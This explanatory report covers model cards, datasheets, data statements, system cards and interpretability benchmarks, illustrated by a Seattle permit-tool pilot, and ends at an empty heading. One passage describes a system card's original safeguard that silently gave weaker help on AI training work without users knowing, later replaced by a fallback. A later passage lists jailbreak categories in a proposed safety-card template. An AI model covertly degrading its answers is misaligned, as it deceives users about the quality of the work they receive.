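# Interpretability benchmarks and standardised documentation for deployed machine-learning systems

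## What are standard documentation and interpretability benchmarks for?

Standard documentation means structured documents in which developers describe what a dataset, model or whole system is for, how they tested it and where it fails. Interpretability benchmarks are standard tests of the methods researchers use to explain why a model gives its outputs. Researchers proposed the two best-known document formats, the datasheet for datasets and the model card, in 2018. Hundreds of vendors have since filled in similar forms for American local governments, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation.

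Standard documentation and interpretability benchmarks are both responses to how little organisations know about the machine-learning systems they use. An organisation has usually not built the system itself, and it cannot inspect the training data, repeat the tests or follow the computation that leads to an answer. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that people choosing a trained model had no way to understand its systematic effects before deploying it. The first people to discover the errors were often the users harmed by them.

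### A city considers a permit tool

Someone who wants to build a townhouse in Seattle submits drawings and forms, waits about a month for the city's corrections, makes them and submits again. The median application of this sort goes through 2.6 rounds of completeness checks and then 3.7 rounds of review against the building and land-use codes. Several companies sell software that looks for mistakes before the city does. Honolulu was one of the first cities to adopt such a tool, CivCheck, according to Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026). Seattle tested CivCheck in 2025 before committing to it.

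For the completeness stage, CivCheck's employees ran 29 past applications through the software, and CivCheck and the city compared the output with what city staff had found by hand. The software caught 48 of the 90 reasons for rejection that staff had logged, or 53%. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* gives the result as 87% (48 of 55) because it excludes 35 reasons concerning requirements that nobody had set the software to check. Both figures are correct, but the lower one matters more to an applicant hoping to avoid a month's wait. The Florida League of Cities' *Buyers Guide AI Tools for Building Permitting* (2026) concludes from Seattle's experience that pre-screening saves a full round only when it catches everything a reviewer would.

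The code-review stage needs the same care. On 57 applications, the software's result matched the reviewer's in 91.7% of checks. It passed something the reviewer wanted corrected in 6.4% and flagged something the reviewer accepted in 1.9%. These figures add up to 100%, so the 6.4% is a share of all checks, including the many with no faults. The software may have missed a considerably larger share of the real faults.

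Most buyers have far less information. The same Florida guide repeats a claim by the vendor of another tool, SwiftGov, that its reviews of single-family houses are at least 90% accurate. A city with only that figure cannot tell whose plans the vendor used, which rules the software checked or who counted the errors. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, treat an evaluation as a dataset plus a metric, and by that standard a percentage alone is incomplete because it leaves out the dataset. They also examined a disclosure form for a permit-review tool whose vendor had trained it on past project files from municipal permitting departments. The vendor did not name the municipalities, which a buyer would want to know because building rules differ between cities.

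Buyers cannot always get the information they need by asking the vendor. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, five of which could not build AI tools themselves. Vendors often refused requests for basic facts, such as accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. Cities had to sign contracts before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. When cities did get numbers, staff did not always know how to interpret them. One privacy manager asked how her department was supposed to know whether a reported R-squared, a measure of statistical fit, was any good.

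### Datasets, models and systems

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as old permit drawings and the corrections reviewers requested. A model is a program whose internal numbers have been adjusted by a training procedure to fit such examples. A system is the model together with everything around it. CivCheck, for instance, uses AI techniques to turn plans and forms into structured data. It then uses fixed rules to compare the data with the city's requirements, and shows the result on a screen to a person who can override it.

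A good model can be part of a poor system. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, point out that a component may behave differently once engineers connect it to others, which is why some researchers want documentation for the whole system as well as for its parts.

The developer is the organisation that builds or trains a model or system, such as CivCheck's maker. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, as Seattle will be if it goes ahead. Many vendors build on another company's model, so they face the same gap with their supplier that the city faces with them.

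### Component datasheets and nutrition labels

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) takes its name and idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet. A typical example, Texas Instruments' datasheet for the 555 timer chip (1973, revised March 2026), gives a standard supply range of 4.5 to 16 volts and lists the absolute maximum ratings in a separate section. An engineer can use the chip safely without knowing how it was made.

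Gebru and colleagues borrowed the format because small flaws in a part can have large effects on the whole. All capacitors follow the same idealised equation, but real ones depart from it in ways that ruin one circuit and leave another unharmed. A skewed dataset can have similarly uneven effects. They cite tests of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women, a gap that an overall average would have hidden. Such gaps are the reason for demanding disaggregated evaluation, meaning separate test results for each relevant group or condition. Gebru and Mitchell, with their respective colleagues, both found a precedent for this in medicine, where drugs that researchers had tested mostly on men turned out to be riskier for women.

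The comparison with electronics has a weakness, though. Close to 20,000 experts take part in the work of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for how manufacturers make and test components. Machine learning had nothing of the kind when the first model cards appeared; Mitchell and colleagues noted that there were no standard stress tests and no standard way to report results. Unlike a volt, which is the same in every laboratory, "accuracy" depends on which cases somebody chose to count, as the Seattle figures show. Gebru and colleagues were careful to say that they did not intend a datasheet as verification or proof of what a dataset contains.

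The other model was food labelling. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) started from the 1990 American law that put a uniform "Nutrition Facts" panel on packaged food. It cited surveys in which more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when choosing food, and about a third said they had stopped buying something because of it, though people's reports of their own shopping are weak evidence. Governments still use the comparison. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, describes its FactSheet, a form that vendors complete during procurement, as the "nutrition facts" of an AI system. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics uses the same phrase in its *AI Model Card Guidebook & Template* for state agencies.

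The comparison with food labels makes AI documents seem somewhat easier to verify than they are. A food inspector can buy a tin of soup and measure the salt, but a city official who receives a FactSheet generally cannot examine the vendor's training data.

### Where interpretability comes in

Even an honest and complete test report does not explain why a system behaved as it did. If a permit tool flags a bedroom for a missing smoke alarm, anyone can read the fixed rule that requires the alarm. But the software may have failed to detect an alarm that is on the drawing; several of Seattle's reviewers complained that CivCheck did not recognise text in images. When a trained model reads the drawing, there is no written rule that people can check to see why it missed the alarm.

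An interpretability method is a procedure that produces a claim about why a model gives its outputs, or how it computes them. One common kind highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. For the bedroom, it might highlight the spot on the ceiling where the alarm should be. This explanation looks reassuring but could be false, because the model might actually rely on the architect's title block in the corner, having learned during training that certain firms forget their alarms. If so, it will do badly on drawings from a new firm, and the city could not have learned this from the model's accuracy on the old firms' drawings.

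Explanations need testing too. An interpretability benchmark is a fixed set of models, tasks and scores for comparing interpretability methods. In the most direct design, researchers set up a known right answer, called the ground truth, for example by training a model to rely on the title block. They then score whether each method finds it. This tests faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how plausible the explanation looks.

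Developers use standard documentation to report how a system behaved in tests. Interpretability methods produce claims about why it behaved that way, and benchmarks give some measure of how far to trust those claims. A high benchmark score is weaker evidence the more the deployed model differs from the models in the benchmark. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that model cards could cover interpretability, but only in a list of optional extras. If a developer includes a highlighted image in a card without evidence that the highlighting method works on similar models, readers can't tell how far to trust the explanation.

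### How a document could change what people do

A document has an effect only if someone acts differently because of it. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, and sorted the hoped-for benefits into four "theories of change": informing later users, helping teams communicate, prompting ethical reflection, and improving development practice. They found little direct evidence that documents lead to better governance. The same benefits can also be grouped by whether the writer, the reader or an outsider has to act, and each group needs a different kind of evidence.

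One purpose of documentation is to make its writer reflect. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that an awkward question can still change the plan. They oppose automating the answers because a script would let creators skip the thinking. To show that documentation has this effect, a researcher would need evidence that developers did something they would otherwise not have done, such as gathering data on a missing group or running another test. Developers' reports that the form made them think are weak evidence. A link between good documentation and better models is also weak evidence, because careful developers may simply be the ones who write documents.

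Research on food labels shows how large that distortion can be. Australia and New Zealand introduced a voluntary health rating of up to five stars in 2014. *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation* (Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues, 2020) found the label on more than 35% of products that earned four stars or more, and on fewer than 15% of those that earned two or less. A simple comparison would have attributed to the label healthiness that the products already had. The researchers therefore followed the same products over several years and subtracted the change in products that never carried the label. The remaining effect was modest, with sodium falling by 4.0% in New Zealand and 1.4% in Australia. This is also not quite the effect that Gebru and colleagues hope for, because food companies change recipes partly in the expectation that shoppers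 will read the label, while private reflection ought to work even if nobody reads the datasheet.

**The reader decides differently.** A deployer might choose another model, restrict its use, add a human check or decide not to deploy. Seattle's staff did something like this with their own test results, recommending a live trial for the completeness stage only. Evidence of this effect would come from an experiment that gives comparable buyers the same choice, with and without the document, and records what they choose and whether the choice turns out well. Recording outcomes is essential because a document with an inflated accuracy figure would also change decisions.

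Food research again suggests the scale of the effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies and estimated that labels cut consumers' energy intake by 6.6%. Many of the studies did not assign labels at random, and those in restaurants often covered a single meal, as Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) acknowledged. Shoppers can also refuse a product, but not every city employee can. One official whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed refused a purchase after the vendor called its performance data "proprietary", but in other cities the people who reviewed AI tools had no power to stop purchases, which went ahead.

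**Outsiders can use documentation to hold developers to their claims.** Mitchell and colleagues imagined that people harmed by a model could use its card to "pursue remedies". The final version of *Datasheets for Datasets* added investigative journalists to the likely readers, and Winecoff and Bogen expect auditors to compare a company's written claims with its evidence. These uses require claims specific enough to be proved false, such as "48 of 55" rather than "high accuracy". Outsiders also need enough access to check the claims and a way to impose consequences for false ones. Good evidence that this works would be a record of cases in which a regulator, court, customer or reporter caught a misstatement and the developer corrected it, together with an estimate of how many misstatements nobody caught. Kuehnert and colleagues report that the GovAI Coalition reviews the FactSheets it receives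 mainly for completeness and leaves the accuracy of the answers to each government.

This last route can also work against the reader. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk and competition affect how much vendors are willing to disclose in a public form. A vendor that expects outsiders to hold it to every statement has a reason to write vaguely, and the city official choosing a permit tool then learns less.

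## What do model cards and datasheets ask developers to write down?

A model card covers one trained model, and a datasheet covers one dataset. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the card to fit on one or two pages and divided it into nine sections. They wrote two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Some of the answers in these samples are thin, even though the people who designed the form wrote them.

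### The nine sections of a model card

The card opens with model details, which cover who built the model and when, its type, its version and how that differs from the last, its licence, and where to send questions. The version matters to a deployer because the vendor may have since replaced the model the card describes. For a permit-checking model, "version 3.2, retrained to read scanned drawings" would identify the version and what changed, which "our latest AI engine" would not.

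Under intended use, the developer names the main uses, the expected users and the uses to avoid. The smile detector's card lists cartoon effects, photo sorting and descriptions for blind people as intended uses. It excludes detecting emotion, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only what a face looked like. Readers can apply the same reason to rule out uses the card doesn't list, such as scoring a job applicant's enthusiasm. An uninformative answer would be "for image analysis", with no exclusions.

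Factors are things that might affect how well the model works: groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and conditions such as poor light. The developer lists the relevant factors, then the ones actually tested, and explains any difference. For the smile detector, the relevant factors include age, gender, race, skin type, camera and humidity. The card's authors tested only age and gender because no public set of smiling photographs had labels for the other factors.

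The metrics section lists the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the decision threshold, which is the score at which the model's output becomes a "yes". Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing several kinds of error, since the people who run a system and the people it affects care about different ones. Someone running a surveillance camera wants few missed matches, while the people it films want few false matches, and an overall figure such as "over 90% accurate" doesn't show how often each error occurs.

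Mitchell and colleagues want evaluation datasets to be public, so that outsiders can repeat the test, and to include hard cases as well as typical ones. The smile detector's model card falls short of this. The test photographs come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures that also supplied the training photographs, so the results provide little evidence of how well the detector works on ordinary snapshots. The card gives a candid reason for the choice: "Chosen as a basic proof-of-concept".

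The training data section should be as detailed as the evaluation section. If the data is secret, the developer can give less detail but should at least give the distribution of groups. The toxicity card describes its data as proprietary, names Wikipedia and the *New York Times* among the sources of comments, and gives the definition of "toxic" that the labellers used. A newspaper could compare that definition with its own rules for commenters. But the card omits the distribution of groups, even though its authors had set that as the minimum.

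The quantitative analyses section gives the results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. The ethical considerations section covers sensitive data, possible harms and who might suffer them, and what the developer did to reduce them. If the developer cannot tell how likely a harm is, they should record that they considered it and that its likelihood is unknown. In the smile card, this section contains only a note that the photographs show public figures and that nobody inferred new information about them. It doesn't mention that a blind user has no easy way to notice a wrong description.

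A model card ends with caveats and recommendations. The smile card does better in this section because it gives specific warnings that the test ignored skin type and treated gender as binary, and it describes the dataset that a proper test would need.

A developer can fill in all nine sections of a model card and still mislead readers. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card's quality depends on its writer's integrity. They doubt that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, and they also recommend outside audits.

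### What the sample cards showed

The smile detector's results use four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model classifies as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it classifies as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" predictions that are wrong. Overall, all four rates were between 4% and 14%.

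The results were less even across groups. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, which means that many of the older men labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an application that finds "fun moments" but might not suit a diverse audience. They added that extra training on photographs of older men could help.

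The result for older men is hard to interpret because a false discovery rate also depends on how often a group smiles. Suppose a detector misses 10% of smiles and wrongly flags 10% of unsmiling faces in every group. If 50 out of 100 people are smiling, it flags 45 correctly and 5 wrongly, a false discovery rate of 10%. If only 20 are smiling, it flags 18 correctly and 8 wrongly, and the rate rises to 31%, even though the detector works equally well on both groups' faces. Training on more photographs of older men would help if the model misclassifies their faces, but much less if they smile less often for the camera. Publishing all four rates helps readers distinguish between these explanations.

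The toxicity card compares two versions of a model from Jigsaw, Google's unit for online safety. Its measure is based on the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The card uses a "pinned" form of this measure, which mixes comments about one group with a background sample of comments about others. Without the background sample, a model could do well on the measure by ranking comments containing the word "gay" correctly among themselves, even if it scored all of them too high.

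Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 treated the terms much more evenly. A card for version 1 would have misinformed anyone using version 5. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine cards could help developers find such faults earlier. This example isn't evidence of that, since users had already reported the problem. The testers also measured the improvement on artificial sentences, which they made by inserting different identity terms into templates. That design isolates the effect of a single word, but according to the card, it covers only a small set of very specific comments.

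### How an average hides a group

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The model gets 95% of group A right, which is 855 cases, and 70% of group B, which is 70 cases. That makes 925 correct answers out of 1,000, and the developer can truthfully publish an accuracy of 92.5%. Each group counts in proportion to its size:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

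Someone in group B faces a 30% chance of error, six times the chance in group A. The average would also mislead a deployer whose population differs from the developer's. In a city where half the cases come from group B, the same model would be right 82.5% of the time, provided its accuracy within each group stayed the same. A deployer who has the accuracy for each group can calculate this.

Separate results for each factor can still hide a gap, as Mitchell and colleagues illustrate with a lawsuit. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a case accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in the factory. Looking at combined characteristics, such as race and gender together, is called intersectional analysis.

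In the worked example, group B might consist of 80 younger people, with 62 correct answers, and 20 older people, with 8. Accuracy is then 77.5% for the younger people and 40% for the older ones. The 40% figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 20 cases. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 22% to 61%. The interval is about 60% to 78% for group B as a whole and about 93% to 96% for group A.

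The groups shrink quickly as the developer adds factors. Two genders, four age bands and six skin types make 48 combinations, so 1,000 cases leave an average of about 21 for each. With 48 confidence intervals at the 95% level, two or three will probably miss the true value by chance, and the group with the worst result may look worst only by chance. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases.

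Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals and suggest artificial test cases where real ones are scarce. Developers can also decide before testing which few combinations matter for the intended use, then collect enough cases for those. For the rest, "12 cases, too few to judge" is a better entry than a bare percentage or a blank.

Developers also need to know which group each person belongs to. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as someone's perception. The smile detector's age and gender labels came from annotators who looked at the photographs. Better labels require collecting more personal data, and Gebru and colleagues point out that privacy may prevent dataset creators from having group labels at all.

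### The datasheet's seven stages

Gebru and colleagues' published datasheet has 50 questions, grouped into stages that follow a dataset's life, plus an "Any other comments?" at the end of each stage. The questions below are paraphrases.

| Stage | Sample question | What a reader can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset, and who paid for it? | Compare the original task with the new one |
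| Composition | If it is a sample, how did you check that it represents the whole? | Look for missing places or groups |
| Collection | Did the people in the data know about it and consent? | Judge the privacy risk |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did you keep the raw data? | Redo the cleaning for another purpose |
| Uses | For which tasks should nobody use it? | Rule out a bad match |
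| Distribution | What licence and outside restrictions apply? | Check whether a product may use it |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how will users hear of it? | Find out whether a copy is out of date |

A good answer limits what the reader may assume. Gebru and colleagues wrote a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of photographs, and gave its specific task as deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A company that wants to estimate people's ages would know from this that the collection was not built for that purpose, which it could not have learned from a general answer such as "to advance research in computer vision".

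Gebru and colleagues took about two years to settle the questions. They drafted them from their own experience, then tested them on the face collection and on a dataset for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They chose these two largely because the original documentation was so good, which made the test easy. They still found gaps and repetition, and they could not answer some questions about the text dataset. They then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies and noted where the wording failed.

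In response, the researchers reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no and added the stage on uses. They also broke up a section on legal and ethical matters and spread its questions through the form, where teams were less likely to skip them. Lawyers prompted them to replace questions about whether a dataset complies with a regulation, which require a legal judgement, with factual ones, for example about notice and consent. These are easier to answer, but they leave the reader to work out what the facts mean in law. The final list omits a question from the January 2020 draft about the money and energy used in collection.

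All this testing checked whether people could and would answer the questions. It did not measure whether having a datasheet helps readers choose better datasets.

### Data statements, nutrition labels and Data Cards

Other researchers designed forms for narrower audiences or narrower types of data. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed one for collections of text and speech. Its intended readers include people who build, deploy or are affected by language software. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two conferences in which 33% to 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English.

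The first version of the data statement had nine elements. The distinctive ones record the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the speakers and of the annotators, who label what the speakers said. One sample statement describes about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, around 23% of which were reactions to an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*. The 16 expert annotators had informal training in gender studies and critical race theory, and most were native speakers of Danish. A company planning to use the labels to moderate a forum for American teenagers would want to know this. A datasheet might omit it, because its questions cover who did the work and what they were paid but don't specifically include an annotator's native language. However, the first version of the data statement had no element for annotators' pay or for the dataset's upkeep.

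In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe revising the form after a three-day online workshop in 2020 for 38 practitioners from 16 countries, who brought 29 datasets. Participants drafted statements by interviewing one another, with an outsider asking the dataset's creator a question about each element. The workshop led to seven new elements, including limitations, preprocessing and ethical review, and one merger, for a total of 15. The recording quality element had covered microphones and cameras, but participants also used it for faulty text scanning and dead links, so the researchers widened it. After comparing the result with the datasheet, they expanded five descriptions but added no elements. Nearly all the participants were creators of language datasets, so the workshop tested the form on writers far more than on readers.

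The third version of the data statement has 17 elements, including distribution and maintenance. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present it as a planning tool as well as a record in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They advise drafting the statement before collecting any data and consulting language communities early about which demographic categories fit them.

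The Dataset Nutrition Label is meant for a different reader, a data specialist who must decide quickly whether a dataset is sound. In a survey by Holland and colleagues, 74% of respondents said their organisation had no explicit best practices for examining data before building a model. The 2018 prototype has seven modules. They range from basic facts such as file size, licence and the share of missing cells to charts of how columns relate to each other and to outside sources such as the census. A chart comparing the data with the census could reveal that a postcode column closely tracks race, which a written description might omit. Software can produce some of the modules with little human effort.

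The prototype label, however, handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows and had no module for consent or for uses to avoid. Only the basic facts were required, so a valid label could contain very little. Later versions have moved closer to the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues report that the label's makers adopted some of the datasheet's questions, and The Data Nutrition Project designed its third version for a data scientist looking for a dataset for a particular purpose.

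In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe Google's version, a template with 31 themes that they developed inside the company over two years while producing 22 cards with 12 teams. They wrote it for "agents", their term for people who use a dataset or decide whether others may, such as engineers, lawyers and internal reviewers. They excluded people who use the finished product, who they thought needed a different kind of explanation.

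The template's main addition is that it layers questions from broad to detailed. A broad question might be whether the data contains sensitive information about people. A narrower one would cover which attributes it contains and whether the team collected them on purpose. The most detailed would be why the team included them and how that might affect use. In one card, for a set of 100,000 marked regions in photographs, the label for a person's apparent age was "unknown" in nearly 40% of cases, and reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable. The team attributed the unknowns to the 30% of regions that took up less than 1% of the picture, and added a section on region size. Even if all those regions had an unknown age, they would account for only about three-quarters of the unknowns, so a reader might fairly have asked for a fuller explanation.

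### Short or full

People are more likely to write and read a short document. One of Google's cards took about 20 hours to write, and Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet always takes time and that companies will have to change their routines and incentives to accommodate the work. In their 2020 draft, they expected teams to write datasheets only if the work fitted their existing processes, even if this sometimes meant documenting less.

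But the questions that are easiest to keep may be the least useful. Pushkarna and colleagues found that broad questions were the easiest to answer, but the answers gave readers relatively little. Detailed questions about reasons and assumptions were the hardest, because teams had to put into words what they knew but had never written down, and those were the answers that helped people assess risk. The people who designed the template observed this at a single company, but it fits the sample cards above, where the most useful entries explain why a limit exists.

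Bender and Friedman proposed both a long and a short statement for each dataset. The long statement accompanies the dataset, and every paper that uses the data includes a summary of 60 to 100 words with a link to the long one. That seems the best of the available compromises, though it depends on people following the link.

### Free text or fixed fields

Fixed fields make documents easier to compare. A deployer can search hundreds of cards for datasets that contain health records, and software can fill in counts and averages more reliably than an engineer working by hand. Free text is harder to search, but it lets developers explain their reasons. McMillan-Major and colleagues share Gebru and colleagues' objection to automated answers, and add that documents designed for machines would be harder for people to read. They make an exception for standard language codes, which would let a program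 list the languages that no dataset covers.

Pushkarna and colleagues would automate statistics where a program is more accurate than a person, and leave assumptions and reasons to people. Their readers held strong views on leaving these to people. The same division could apply to programs that draft entire cards.

Bender and Friedman imagined a 2028 in which a strict standard backfires. A research association makes data statements compulsory, with rigid fields, and rejects papers from researchers in under-represented regions whose statements fall short. Other researchers stop creating datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. At Google, teams copied answers even without a strict standard. They often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template, and carried wrong answers from one card to the next. They also deleted questions and wrote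 "N/A" when they were unsure. This can happen with both free text and fixed fields, and catching it takes a reviewer who knows the dataset.

### Web-scale and changing data

The forms work best for a dataset that a known team collected once. Many datasets come from websites, and their creators never met the people whose words or pictures they took, so they can't report those people's ages and had no way to ask for consent. Gebru and colleagues suggest reporting group-level facts when individual ones are missing. For example, nobody has demographic details for each writer in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, but aggregate figures for the workforce exist.

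The designers hold that a stated unknown is still information, even though a datasheet for a large web crawl might consist mostly of "unknown". Participants in Google's studies rated known gaps as highly as known facts, and they wanted to know whether a team was withholding something or had never found it out. An entry of "N/A" leaves that unclear. Bender and Friedman's hate-speech sample makes it clear by stating that nobody approached the tweets' writers. It then gives the curators' impressions of the writers' age and ethnicity, labelled as impressions.

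The creators of a web crawl know the rules they used to select text, and those rules may matter more than any demographic table. Bender and Friedman describe a hypothetical hospital in Abuja that adopts an American program for detecting disease outbreaks from tweets. The program fails because its component for recognising English was trained on edited American and British text and discards most of the local tweets as foreign. A developer who filters a web crawl with a similar component could lose Nigerian English in the same way. No one can read billions of pages to find such a gap, but the developer can record which filter they used, what text it was trained on and how much it removed.

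Data that keeps changing also needs dates. Gebru and colleagues recommend an updated datasheet with each new version of a dataset that changes rarely. For continuous streams, their draft suggests recording a rate, such as items per second, instead of a total. McMillan-Major and Bender want a numbered statement for every numbered version of the data. Pushkarna and colleagues would connect the card to the software that processes the data, so that the figures update automatically. Somebody would still have to notice when the accompanying written explanation is no longer true.

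## How is a whole deployed system documented?

Most products contain more than the model that a model card describes. A chat assistant also has a system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation), filters that block some questions or answers, and often tools such as web search. Some assistants pass certain questions to a different model. The developer can change any of these parts without retraining anything. The model card would still describe the model accurately, but users would learn little about the product from it.

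Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two systems that use the same language model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a lower level of safeguards. A virologist might therefore get an answer from Mythos but a refusal from Fable, a difference that a card for the model alone would not show.

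### A card that went out of date in two days

Anthropic published the card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The card described new safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models, such as by working on training pipelines. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted the original wording, which included "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". A company using Fable to repair its training code could have received a deliberately weaker answer without knowing it.

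Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 11 June. According to the changelog, the earlier version described the initial form of these safeguards, and the new form triggers a fallback to an Opus model, from another line in Anthropic's range. Anyone who had saved the first PDF now had a wrong account of what the product did with such requests. To reflect the change, Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguard, deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the old version (whether they behave as their developers intend), and amended a passage on the model's welfare.

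Anthropic corrected its card quickly and dated the correction, which is about the best a deployer can do. OpenAI often publishes a supplement instead. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, refers readers to the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 because its safety measures are "largely the same". Readers have to compare three documents and still may not know which safety measures differ. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an October addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card and listed GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. The company also has a web page for results that change after release. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI's explanation that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch".

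### Suppliers' declarations and use-case cards

IBM's researchers designed the FactSheet for a whole AI service. They borrowed the idea of a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states on its own responsibility that a product meets certain standards. In an IBM FactSheet, the supplier declares the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. Because a service may combine several models, the supplier can report results for the combination that a customer actually buys. (The GovAI Coalition's procurement form has the same name but is a different document.)

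A declaration still relies on the supplier's own claims. Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, compared several formats for use in medicine. They gave IBM's format partial credit for reporting results by subgroup, but none for separating the performance a developer claims from the performance someone else has confirmed. They were proposing a competing format, so their scoring deserves some caution, but the distinction is important.

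Use-case cards, which Hupont and colleagues proposed in 2023, document a particular use of a system. The author fills in a template on the intended purpose and the people involved, and draws a diagram of how they interact with the system. Seattle's permit software, which applicants run before submitting their plans, would need a second card if reviewers also relied on it to approve plans. A model card would give the same error rate for both uses, but a missed fault may delay an applicant by a month in the first and could leave a bedroom without a smoke alarm in the second.

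### Inside a frontier system card

The companies that train the most capable models now publish a system card with most major releases. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to fit on one or two. An early chapter describes the safeguards, and the next covers severe risks, including tests of dangerous biological knowledge and evidence about alignment. Later chapters cover model welfare and capabilities. Most of the evidence is test results, such as performance on Vending-Bench, in which the model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Some comes from outside Anthropic, which credits the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with contributing to one of the biology tests.

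Some of the conclusions depend on earlier cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argues that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but if the judgement about Fable 5 was wrong, the case for Opus 5 is weaker.

Cards also differ in how they group models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers three models of different sizes and prices. OpenAI treats all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, two of the categories in its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards.

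An outsider can check only part of a system card. Anyone with a subscription can rerun public tests on Fable and try to get round its filters, but cannot test the same model without the filters, read unpublished test questions or inspect the training data. OpenAI's update for GPT-5.2 describes the model's training data as coming from the public internet, partner companies, users, and human trainers and researchers. A reader could not tell from this whether the data included much text in, say, Yoruba.

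Anthropic's other corrections of 11 June show how hard errors are to spot from outside. Charts in three sections were labelled "Mythos" but showed results for Fable, which readers had almost no chance of noticing. The company also corrected the reported setting at which Fable did best on Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort". Someone willing to pay for the computing could have questioned the original claim by repeating the test.

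### A safety card for models that anyone can alter

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, for others to download, modify and pass on. The developer cannot write a system card for the resulting products, because other people choose the prompts and filters and may remove the safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a "safety card" for the people who build on such a model.

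Much of the form covers heritage, meaning the other models that shaped this one. A developer can train a new model on an older model's answers without copying its parameters, and the new model may pick up some of the older one's behaviours, such as which topics it refuses to discuss. The developer therefore lists which models influenced the new one, how they did so, and what share of the training data came from them. A related part covers alignment provenance. For each stage of safety training, the developer records whether people or another AI judged the answers. If an AI did, the developer names it and states what proportion of its judgements people checked.

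The developer also reports how the model responded to five kinds of misuse: a direct harmful request, a reworded one, a role-play, a gradual escalation over several messages, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards). The template's sample answer begins "Refuses 95% of direct requests", and the developer adds the test's size, its date and who or what scored it. A closing notice states that the information applies only to the documented release and that anyone who modifies the model must test it again.

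Chae and colleagues want "concrete, checkable disclosures", and the 95% figure is one. But much of the form is tick-boxes, such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", with no threshold for how often a model must resist. Two developers whose models fail 1% and 30% of the time could both honestly tick that box. Results on standard safety benchmarks are optional. The researchers acknowledge that developers may report selectively, and hope that pairing the card with a usage policy and a matching licence will make this harder. They leave it to future studies to test whether the arrangement reduces misuse.

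### Cards for hospitals

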